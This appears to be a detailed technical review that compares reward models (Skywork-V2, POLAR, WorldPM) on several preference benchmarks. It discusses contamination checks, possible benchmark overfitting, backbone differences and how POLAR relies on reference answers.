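V2-Llama-8B does not lead JudgeBench if language models that reason at length are included. OpenAI's o3-mini scores 86.2 at its highest setting, 6.2 points more than V2-Llama-8B. Most of that gap comes from the 42 coding pairs, which make up a quarter of the score because Kunlun weights the four categories equally. o3-mini gets all of them right and V2-Llama-8B gets 33. Over all 350 pairs, o3-mini gets 283 right and V2-Llama-8B gets 275. V2-Llama-8B does better on knowledge, with 76.6% against 67.5%.

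Best-of-N selection also improved. On PPE Correctness, the first-generation Skywork-Llama model picked worse answers when choosing from 32 than when choosing from only a few. Liu and colleagues report that the V2 models' picks keep improving as the number of answers grows, except those of the 1.7-billion-parameter model on advanced science questions.

### An 8-billion-parameter model level with its teachers

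Liu and colleagues also combined all the language models that had labelled their data into a single judge that decides by vote. These include models far larger than V2-Llama-8B, some of them with web search.

| | V2-Llama-8B | Combined language models |
|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench | 96.4 | 93.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| PPE Preference | 77.3 | 75.7 |
| PPE Correctness | 83.4 | 89.6 |
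| RMB | 86.4 | 82.6 |
| RM-Bench | 92.8 | 89.0 |
| JudgeBench | 80.0 | 87.8 |

The averages are almost equal, at 85.8 and 86.0. The combined judge scores higher on the two benchmarks that require working out whether a difficult answer is correct. This is expected, because Sun and colleagues found that judges struggle with problems they can't solve, and a model built on Llama 3.1 8B can solve far fewer of them than the labelling models can.

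The result on RM-Bench is harder to explain. The benchmark's wrong answers contain small errors in facts, mathematics and code, so the ability to solve problems should help there too, yet the small model leads by 3.8 points. One innocent explanation is that training on millions of pairs made it better than a prompted judge at ignoring length and formatting. It may also have adapted to the benchmarks in a way the labelling models have not.

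### Evidence against fitting to several benchmarks at once

Skywork-V2's lead on all seven benchmarks doesn't rule out fitting to them, because a developer can fit every benchmark it tests on. Kunlun guarded against this more carefully than it did with its first generation. It removed every training pair that shared a sequence of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. It later searched both prompts and answers for shared sequences of 5 to 13 words and had a large Qwen model check the matches. It reports that none was a real leak. It also chose checkpoints by their accuracy on the gold pairs rather than their benchmark scores.

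The first of these filters looked for shared sequences of 13 words, so it could miss a shorter prompt even if it was identical to a test prompt. This matters most for PPE Preference, whose prompts come from Chatbot Arena. Visitors to that site often type short questions, and the public datasets Kunlun tested include two collections of votes from it. The later search covers most such prompts, but its result depends on the Qwen model's judgement. Kunlun has not published the 26 million pairs, so nobody outside the company can repeat the search.

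Leaked votes still probably don't explain the score of 77.3. A reward model that Kunlun trained on only one of those collections, with about 100,000 votes, scored 69.4 on PPE Preference. That is the best result of any public dataset, but it is almost eight points lower than V2-Llama-8B's.

RewardBench 2 provides better evidence, because Ai2 published it in June 2025, when most of the nine months of labelling must have been over. Kunlun could not have used it in the ablations. Malik and colleagues still rank V2-Llama-8B first in their main results, at 84.1. They give V2-Qwen3-8B 78.4 overall and 50.0 in Precise instruction following, while Kunlun reports 78.2 and 49.1. Because these scores differ, they probably come from separate runs, at least for the Qwen model.

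Skywork-V2 also improves in the RewardBench 2 domains that are less like the original RewardBench. The first-generation models ranked high partly because of their scores on Safety and Focus, the domains most like the original. The scores below compare V2-Llama-8B with Skywork-Llama-8B v0.2, which has the same backbone.

| Domain of RewardBench 2 | Skywork-Llama-8B v0.2 | V2-Llama-8B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
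| Precise instruction following | 40.6 | 66.3 | +25.7 |
| Math | 60.1 | 77.6 | +17.5 |
| Factuality | 69.7 | 84.6 | +14.9 |
| Ties | 71.7 | 81.2 | +9.5 |
| Focus | 94.1 | 98.4 | +4.3 |
| Safety | 94.2 | 96.7 | +2.5 |

The model improved most where its predecessor was weak, gaining 15 points in Factuality and 26 in following exact instructions. Focus and Safety had little room left to improve. Further tuning to the old benchmark alone would not have produced the gains in Factuality and instruction following.

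### Evidence for it

Kunlun measured its ablations by the average score on the other six benchmarks. The team worked on the project for months and could see from these results which kinds of filtering and labelling raised the scores.

Luck in choosing among designs explains little of this lead. Picking the best of 100 equally good pipelines would add only about 1.3 points by chance, while V2-Llama-8B leads INF-ORM by almost 13 on these six benchmarks. The greater risk is that Kunlun kept labelling habits that raise benchmark scores but help little elsewhere. We can't tell such habits from better judgement using the benchmark scores alone.

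The March 2026 version of the paper also describes work that cannot have been part of the original release. It lists GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 among the models that labelled data in the final stage, but both came out in August 2025, a month after Skywork-V2. The extended search for leaks probably also took place after the release, because it used a newer language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507. Kunlun may have continued labelling for later models and described everything together. Some details of the published pipeline may therefore not apply to the downloadable reward models.

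### The jump at 8 billion parameters

V2-Llama-8B scores 92.8 on RM-Bench and V2-Qwen3-8B scores 82.6, although the two models have the same size, data and training settings. The scores of the smaller models from both families follow the same trend, so the difference is not a general advantage of Llama over Qwen.

| Backbone | Average of seven benchmarks | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard | RM-Bench average |
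|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 72.3 | 91.3 | 79.9 | 57.8 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 | 91.5 | 84.1 | 67.8 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 92.1 | 84.7 | 67.9 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |

From 1 to 3 billion parameters, the Llama models gain 4.8 points on RM-Bench, or about 3.0 for each doubling in size. At that rate the 8-billion-parameter model would score about 85, but it scores more than seven points higher. The Qwen models' gains, by contrast, shrink with size. V2-Llama-8B leads V2-Qwen3-8B by 16.4 points on hard comparisons and by 9.3 on normal ones, where both answers have the same style, so resistance to style explains only part of the gap between them.

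Kunlun's claim to lead every benchmark depends on V2-Llama-8B and its 40M variant. Without them, INF-ORM would still lead the original RewardBench, LMUnit would lead RewardBench 2, and RM-R1 would lead RM-Bench with 83.9. Among the reward models in the table, the other V2 models would lead only on PPE and JudgeBench.

Liu and colleagues do not explain the gap. Leaked test items in the shared data can't fully explain it, since they should have raised V2-Qwen3-8B's score as well. Test items in Meta's training data for Llama 3.1 8B can't fully explain it either, because the first-generation Skywork-Llama-8B v0.1 has the same backbone and scores only 71.8 on RM-Bench in Kunlun's tests.

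A more plausible cause is that Kunlun developed its data with this backbone. The training curve in the paper comes from an early version of V2-Llama-8B. If the reward models that filtered the data were also built on Llama 3.1 8B, filtering would have found that backbone's mistakes and kept the pairs that corrected them. A Qwen model makes different mistakes and would benefit less. Liu and colleagues do not name the backbone of the filtering models, so this is a guess.

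Another Kunlun experiment suggests that V2-Llama-8B is not unique. Gemma 2 9B, trained on the same data, averages 82.8 over the seven benchmarks and scores 86.1 on RM-Bench, between the two 8-billion-parameter models. On PPE Preference it scores 76.9, almost as high as V2-Llama-8B, while V2-Qwen3-8B scores 70.6 and a model built on Qwen2.5 7B scores 66.4. Perhaps the two Qwen backbones instead learn unusually little from this data.

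These Gemma results may be unreliable, because the same table has different scores for older models than Kunlun's main results. GRM-gemma2-2B scores 80.5 on the original RewardBench and 69.4 on JudgeBench in this table, but 88.5 and 63.5 in the main results. INF-ORM's RM-Bench score is 73.8 in one and 75.4 in the other.

The new data improved Gemma's score considerably, though the exact score is uncertain. Wang and colleagues, who studied ways to reduce reward models' preference for style, trained Gemma 2 9B on Kunlun's first-generation v0.2 data and measured 66.9 on RM-Bench, 19 points below what Kunlun reports for the same backbone with the new data. They also list RM-Bench scores for the V2 models, but those match Kunlun's to the last digit and are probably copies, so they do not settle whether 92.8 is right.

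### Training language models with Skywork-V2

Kunlun used four of its reward models to train two small language models by reinforcement learning. It then tested the trained models on four collections of open-ended questions (MT-Bench, WildBench and two versions of Arena-Hard). The table shows the average score.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 33.2 | 40.0 |
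| With Skywork-Llama-8B v0.2 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| With Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| With V2-Qwen3-4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| With V2-Llama-8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| The developer's own chat version | 40.2 | 51.2 |

The four reward models rank in the same order for both language models. V2-Llama-8B beats the larger first-generation model by 6.5 points on Llama and 3.3 on Qwen, and both language models trained with it score slightly above the chat versions that Meta and Alibaba released. In Ai2's experiments, a reward model worked badly when its backbone differed from the language model being trained, but here a Llama reward model gave the best result on Qwen.

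However, the set-up favours Skywork-V2. Kunlun took the training prompts from its own pool of preference data, which the V2 models had trained on and the first generation mostly had not. Ai2 found that unfamiliar prompts alone can lower a reward model's results by one to four points in this kind of training. Language models grade the answers in all four tests and also labelled most of Kunlun's data, so the tests may favour the same kinds of answers as the data. Each result also seems to come from a single run. Kunlun didn't include V2-Qwen3-8B, so the experiment can't show whether V2-Llama-8B, which scores ten points higher on RM-Bench, also trains a better language model.

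Kunlun also compared its models and GPT-4o with human judgements on a private set of preference pairs, whose size Liu and colleagues do not give. V2-Llama-8B agreed with people 81.2% of the time, V2-Qwen3-4B 75.6% and GPT-4o 74.3%.

### Newer tests by other researchers

Benchmarks published after July 2025 are a better check for overfitting, since Kunlun could not have tuned its released models to them. Two such benchmarks include V2-Llama-8B, and it does poorly on both.

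The first concerns writing. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests how well reward models judge whether a text meets detailed requirements, and a reward model trained to make that judgment.

| Judge | Correlation score |
|---|---|
| Human annotators | 95.7 |
| The paper's own 7B reward model | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | 93.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted | 85.4 |
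| V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.5 |
| V2-Llama-8B | 75.4 |

V2-Llama-8B scores ten points lower than a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model that had no training as a judge. It also scores seven points lower than V2-Qwen3-8B, which it beat on all seven of Kunlun's benchmarks. Both models also outscore it on the paper's two other measures. If V2-Llama-8B's extra points on RM-Bench reflected a generally better ability to judge quality, it should have stayed ahead of V2-Qwen3-8B.

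One writing benchmark is not enough to show that Skywork-V2 lacks a lead. Creative writing made up only about 4% of Kunlun's data, and the Qwen3 backbone may contain more knowledge about this kind of task. The researchers also had an interest in showing that existing reward models fall short.

Scalar reward models, which output only a score, are often weak at judging writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of creative texts chosen so that neither had an objective advantage. Scalar models averaged 52.7%, close to guessing, while generative models that reason first averaged 81.8%. Larger models did no better, and the accuracy of individual models ranged from 18% to 92% depending on the genre. These averages cover a whole class of models, so they can't be attributed to Skywork-V2 in particular, but they show how little the usual benchmarks measure taste.

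The second new test is about when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators compared answers that drew on stored memories with answers that did not, and preferred the ones with memories in 45.0% of 291 cases. V2-Llama-8B scored those answers higher in 81.1% of cases. Its choices matched the annotators' 52.9% of the time, slightly less often than always picking the answer without memories would (55.0%). The standard error is about three points, so its accuracy is indistinguishable from guessing.

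When the researchers removed the memories from the reward model's input, its agreement rose to 58.8% and it chose the answers with memories only 19.6% of the time. The model seems to score an answer higher for using whatever the prompt contains, whether or not a person would want that. This is reasonable on RewardBench 2, where the best answer usually sticks closely to the question. Kunlun did not train the model to judge the use of memories, so the failure shows a limit to its range but is not direct evidence of fitting.

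Together, the two new tests are evidence against V2-Llama-8B being the best reward model for every purpose. They provide much less evidence about its lead in mathematics, code and factual questions, which neither test covers.

### Who leads each benchmark now

V2-Llama-8B was still first on Ai2's public RewardBench 2 leaderboard in early 2026, according to *One Bias After Another* (2026), which examined three V2 models for biases. Kunlun reports a higher score, 86.5, for its experimental 40M variant, which Malik and colleagues' main results don't include.

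A general-purpose model has since come close to V2-Llama-8B or passed it. In June 2026, Yue and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash instructions for judging each domain, which another copy of the model had written from 100 example items. It scored 86.8 on the remaining items, excluding Ties. V2-Llama-8B averages 84.7 on the same five domains, but over all their items, so the comparison is too uneven to name a winner. V2-Llama-8B is six points ahead in Focus. DeepSeek is ahead by ten points in Precise instruction following and seven in Math, though only 60 and 83 items were left in those domains.

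The RM-Bench, PPE and JudgeBench papers all date from 2024, before Skywork-V2 existed, so its scores on these benchmarks come from Kunlun. The scores show which model led in July 2025, but not which leads in October 2026. On RM-Bench, the 40M variant scores 96.0 and V2-Llama-8B scores 92.8. The general-purpose Qwen3.5-27B, which was not trained as a reward model, reached 89.8 in the 2026 Skill-RM paper, so the lead over prompted judges has become small.

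In Kunlun's results, the 40M variant and V2-Llama-8B score highest on PPE Preference, with 79.8 and 77.3. Kunlun's combined judge beats both on PPE Correctness, with 89.6 against 87.2 and 83.4, and on JudgeBench, with 87.8 against 83.4 and 80.0. On JudgeBench, o3-mini also beats both. It dates from early 2025, so the best current reasoning models probably lead by more.

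## Where POLAR and Qwen's own reward models stand

Alibaba's Qwen group released its WorldPM reward model in May 2025, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory released its POLAR reward models in July, both at about the same time as Skywork-V2. Neither WorldPM nor POLAR appears in the main results of Liu and colleagues at Kunlun or Malik and colleagues at Ai2. Nobody, including the laboratory, seems to have published a score for POLAR-1.8B or POLAR-7B on RewardBench 2, PPE, RM-Bench or JudgeBench. The Qwen group tested WorldPM on PPE and RM-Bench, but under altered rules, and WorldPM also seems to have no published score on RewardBench 2 or JudgeBench.

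### POLAR needs a reference answer

An ordinary reward model reads a prompt and an answer. POLAR also reads a reference answer and scores how closely the candidate matches it. Dou, Liu and colleagues explain the training in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. It has two stages:

1. One language model continues a piece of text twice, and a different language model continues it once. With one of the first model's continuations as the reference, POLAR learns to score that model's other continuation above the second model's. The texts come from 184 language models and training checkpoints, and no one labels them.
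2. People rank three answers to each of about 150,000 prompts. The best answer becomes the reference, and POLAR learns to score the second-best above the worst.

If r(p, A, B) is the score of answer B to prompt p with A as the reference, the loss in the second stage is

−log σ(r(p, A, B) − r(p, A, C)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a reference added to both scores.

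The benchmarks supply only a prompt and the answers to be judged, with no separate reference. If the correct answer were used as the reference, the correct candidate would win because it is a copy of the reference. A program that only checked whether two texts were identical would also get every such item right. InternLM's model card, *POLAR-7B*, has an example that asks for the capital of China, with "Beijing." as the reference. The candidate "Beijing." scores −0.57 and "Shanghai." scores −11.03.

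Another example, from the POLAR paper, shows how much a response gains by copying the reference. The question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference is a short sentence with the correct number, three.

| Candidate | POLAR-7B's score |
|---|---|
| The reference itself | 0.69 |
| The same answer in other words | −1.34 |
| Correct count, letter by letter | −6.48 |
| Wrong count, but three as the final answer | −9.29 |
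| The reference with "2" in place of "3" | −9.52 |

POLAR ranks the right answers above the wrong ones here, so it does more than compare wording. But it scores the copy 7.2 points above the correct letter-by-letter count, more than twice the gap between that count and the short wrong answer.

The style of the reference also affects POLAR's scores. In the model card's version of the question, where the reference counts the letters one by one, the short correct sentence scores −6.71, only 0.4 points above an answer that miscounts the letters but still ends with three. On RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is often longer or better formatted, using a plain or elaborate reference could therefore change POLAR's results.

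### What a fair reference would be

In a fair comparison, the reference would come from a writer who had seen neither the candidates nor the answer key, and the competing reward models would receive it too. POLAR's developers already get references from such writers when they train chatbots. For each of 1.25 million prompts, they took a reference from GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3, chosen at random.

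POLAR's benchmark score would then depend partly on the model that writes the references, and a stronger model would raise the score without any change to POLAR. GPT-4o solves only a little over half of JudgeBench's questions, so many of its references would be wrong, and POLAR would tend to favour whichever candidate made the same mistake.

PPE Correctness could also supply a reference, because each question comes with 32 answers and usually several are right. A tester could use one right answer as the reference and have POLAR rank the rest. But seeing a right answer greatly helps any judge, as Sun and colleagues showed on PPE, so POLAR's score would be comparable only with those of models given the same help. PPE Preference is based on human votes and has no right answers, so a reference there would mostly reflect its writer's taste.

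Dou and colleagues mention a third possibility, which is to use a reference from a different question that requires similar reasoning. Such a reference would not reveal the answer. They report that POLAR could still recognise correct answers this way in early trials, but they give no numbers.

### POLAR's own preference tests

The POLAR paper's main preference test uses RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. It has 3,162 questions with ranked answers. The top answer serves as the reference, and the reward model must score the second above the third. Dou and colleagues also collected real user questions and had annotators rank three answers to each.

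They compared POLAR with InternLM2-7B, InternLM2-20B, the first-generation Skywork 8B and 27B models, and WorldPM-72B-UltraFeedback. Each rival took the test with and without the reference in its prompt, and the main comparison uses the better result. POLAR-7B beat the WorldPM model by 5.8 points on average. A more detailed breakdown covers the smaller POLAR model and two of the rivals:

| Accuracy | POLAR-1.8B | Skywork-27B, no reference | Skywork-27B, with reference | InternLM2-20B, no reference | InternLM2-20B, with reference |
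|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 79.8 | 54.8 | 52.4 | 52.4 | 60.7 |
| Creative writing | 85.5 | 56.6 | 60.5 | 51.3 | 60.5 |
| Chat | 75.1 | 72.3 | 67.2 | 69.5 | 62.1 |
| Coding | 65.8 | 60.5 | 68.4 | 63.2 | 54.0 |
| Harmlessness | 74.2 | 75.9 | 76.1 | 66.8 | 64.8 |
| All 12 categories | 74.0 | 72.4 | 70.6 | 66.7 | 64.5 |

The paper's abstract highlights POLAR's large leads in STEM and creative writing, but these categories are small. The reported percentages are consistent with 84 questions in STEM and 76 in creative writing. Overall, POLAR-1.8B is only 1.6 points ahead of a Skywork model with fifteen times as many parameters. If the average covers all of RMB's questions, the standard error of that difference is up to 1.1 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Weighting the 12 categories equally would widen the lead to 8.3 points.

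The test also suits POLAR because it has exactly the same form as POLAR's second training stage. The rival models had never trained with references and mostly did worse when given one. Dou and some co-authors also helped create RMB.

These RMB scores don't show how the models rank on the four later benchmarks, because RMB is a different test. The changed format also means the scores aren't directly comparable with other RMB results. Skywork-27B can't serve as a reference point either, because its rank among Kunlun's 24 models varies from second to seventeenth, depending on the benchmark and version.

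### Training chatbots with POLAR and its rivals

Dou and colleagues also used each reward model to train four language models with PPO. The table shows the trained models' average scores on 20 public tests, which include mathematics, programming and open-ended chat.

| Reward model | InternLM3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.5 | 47.4 | 55.0 | 64.5 |
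| InternLM2-7B | 57.8 | 48.1 | 55.0 | 64.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | 58.1 | 47.7 | 56.2 | 65.3 |
| Skywork-8B | 57.9 | 49.2 | 57.0 | 66.1 |
| Skywork-27B | 58.3 | 49.4 | 57.8 | 66.6 |
| WorldPM-72B-UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 49.6 | 58.8 | 67.2 |
| POLAR-1.8B | 62.6 | 52.7 | 60.4 | 68.6 |
| POLAR-7B | 63.2 | 56.3 | 60.9 | 70.5 |

The top four places are the same in every column, which makes this better evidence for POLAR than the preference test. It is also the only direct comparison of all these Chinese models, though POLAR's developers ran it. InternLM2-7B does poorly here, but in the Berkeley experiment the chatbot trained with it won more votes than the three trained with other Chinese reward models. That experiment used DPO and human voters, so both results can be right.

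POLAR has the advantage of references from some of the strongest language models of the time. An ablation on the chatbot InternLM3 8B measures how much these references and POLAR's first stage each contribute. With an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the same human rankings but with neither, the chatbot scores 59.7. Adding references raises this to 60.8, and adding the first stage raises it to 63.2. Training the chatbot directly on the reference answers gives 56.4, no better than the starting model.

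The ordinary model scores 59.7, already above Skywork-27B's 58.3, so the human rankings account for part of POLAR's lead. The paper also claims that POLAR needs far fewer labels than its rivals and lists 40 million for Skywork-8B. That figure is the size of Kunlun's second-generation pool, but the paper describes the Skywork models it tested as trained on 80,000 pairs, about half of POLAR's 150,000 examples.

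The preference test predicted these results poorly. POLAR-1.8B and POLAR-7B did about equally well on it, but the Llama chatbot trained with POLAR-7B scores 3.6 points higher than the one trained with POLAR-1.8B. A rank on RewardBench 2 or JudgeBench might be just as poor a predictor of POLAR's value in training.

### WorldPM on PPE and RM-Bench

WorldPM works like an ordinary reward model, so the benchmarks can test it without a reference. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025, *WorldPM*) trained it on 15 million pairs from the StackExchange forums, using users' votes as labels. They then fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter version on three public preference datasets: HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (100,000) and RLHFlow (800,000).

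They changed the tests in two ways. On RM-Bench, they used only the original answers, not the versions in other styles, so there are no easy or hard comparisons. On PPE Correctness, they dropped Claude 3 Haiku's answers to the coding questions because its correct programs were usually the shorter ones. Their main results also adjust for length and formatting, using weights fitted to the test labels. The table uses the unadjusted scores, averaged over each benchmark's parts.

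| Reward model | Original RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench, original answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPM-72B-HelpSteer2 | 92.2 | 65.5 | 70.3 | 79.4 |
| WorldPM-72B-UltraFeedback | 90.2 | 64.5 | 71.2 | 78.4 |
| WorldPM-72B-RLHFlow | 88.5 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 81.3 |
| ArmoRM, measured by the Qwen group | 89.8 | 60.2 | 64.3 | 75.4 |
| ArmoRM, measured by others | 90.4 | 60.6 | 61 | 69.2 |

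ArmoRM's two PPE Preference scores are within half a point of each other, which suggests the changes have little effect on that benchmark and WorldPM's scores there should be roughly comparable with other models'. WorldPM's RLHFlow version would lead Kunlun's 24 earlier models by about four points, and its other two versions would be level with INF-ORM or slightly ahead. All three would score below V2-Qwen3-8B, which scores 70.6.

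On PPE Correctness, the Qwen group reports a score for ArmoRM about three points higher than the Berkeley team's. Subtracting three points from the WorldPM scores gives 67 to 71, which is above INF-ORM's 64.4 and below V2-Qwen3-8B's 75.1. This placing is rough, because dropping the Haiku answers may raise some models' scores more than others.

The RM-Bench scores can't be used for a ranking because they leave out the hard comparisons, on which many reward models do worst. The benchmark also seems to have changed since its paper appeared. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) counts 1,327 items, while the four domains in the RM-Bench paper add up to 1,381. A reduction in Chat from 183 prompts to 129 would explain the difference of 54, and it also fits most of WorldPM's Chat percentages. A revised question set could partly explain why Kunlun's RM-Bench scores differ from the benchmark authors' own.

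Of the three WorldPM versions, the one that scores lowest on the original RewardBench scores highest on RM-Bench and both halves of PPE. A developer choosing by the original RewardBench would have picked the HelpSteer2 version, which scores about three points lower than that version on PPE Preference and about four points lower on PPE Correctness.

### Objective tests improve with scale, human votes do not

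The Qwen group's main question was whether reward models improve steadily with more data and parameters, as language models do. Wang and colleagues trained versions with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and tracked their loss on 12 test sets before any fine-tuning. The results differed by type of test:

- Adversarial tests, whose wrong answers contain planted errors or miss the question. The loss fell steadily with more data at all three sizes.
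- Objective tests, whose answers can be checked, from PPE Correctness and RM-Bench. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of the six. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on harder ones such as GPQA. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six.
- Subjective tests, including the votes in PPE Preference. More data did not lower the loss at any size, and the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion one.

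Style explains part of this. Early in training, WorldPM relied heavily on length. It soon got 82% of pairs right when the better answer was longer but only 57% when it was shorter, and most later progress came on pairs with a shorter better answer. Chatbot Arena's voters like long answers, so a model that comes to rely less on length agrees with them less. After a correction for length and formatting, the largest model did beat the 7-billion-parameter one on the votes. More training data still brought no improvement, so style is not the whole explanation. Qwen's *WorldPM-72B* model card suggests that subjective judgements mix many qualities, and that gains on some cancel losses on others.

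Fine-tuning reduces the contrast but doesn't eliminate it. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters adds about six points on PPE Correctness for each of the three datasets, and two to three on PPE Preference. Kunlun reports 77.3 on PPE Preference for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on different data, so WorldPM's scores there are not near a ceiling.

Before WorldPM, Qwen had already built a general reward model, Qwen-2.5-72B-RM, which Wang and colleagues used to filter forum data. The Qwen group's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives that model's results on PPE, RMB and the original RewardBench.

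### Qwen as a backbone

Other developers made many of the reward models with Qwen in their names, so those models' scores are evidence about the Qwen backbone rather than Alibaba's own reward models.

Malik and colleagues trained two backbones of similar size on the same combination of Skywork's and Ai2's preference data. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 73.3 on RewardBench 2, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8. The Qwen version did better in Math and Ties and worse in Safety. Each average has a standard error of more than a point, so neither backbone is clearly better overall.

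Kunlun's second generation showed a much larger gap in Llama's favour, with V2-Llama-8B ten points ahead of V2-Qwen3-8B on RM-Bench. The order reverses on *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark of long counselling conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy, where V2-Qwen3-8B scores 72.3 and V2-Llama-8B scores 59.3. Even the Qwen3 version with 0.6 billion parameters does better than V2-Llama-8B, at 62.1. The Llama backbone alone cannot explain V2-Llama-8B's low score, because Ai2's reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 76.7 on the same benchmark.
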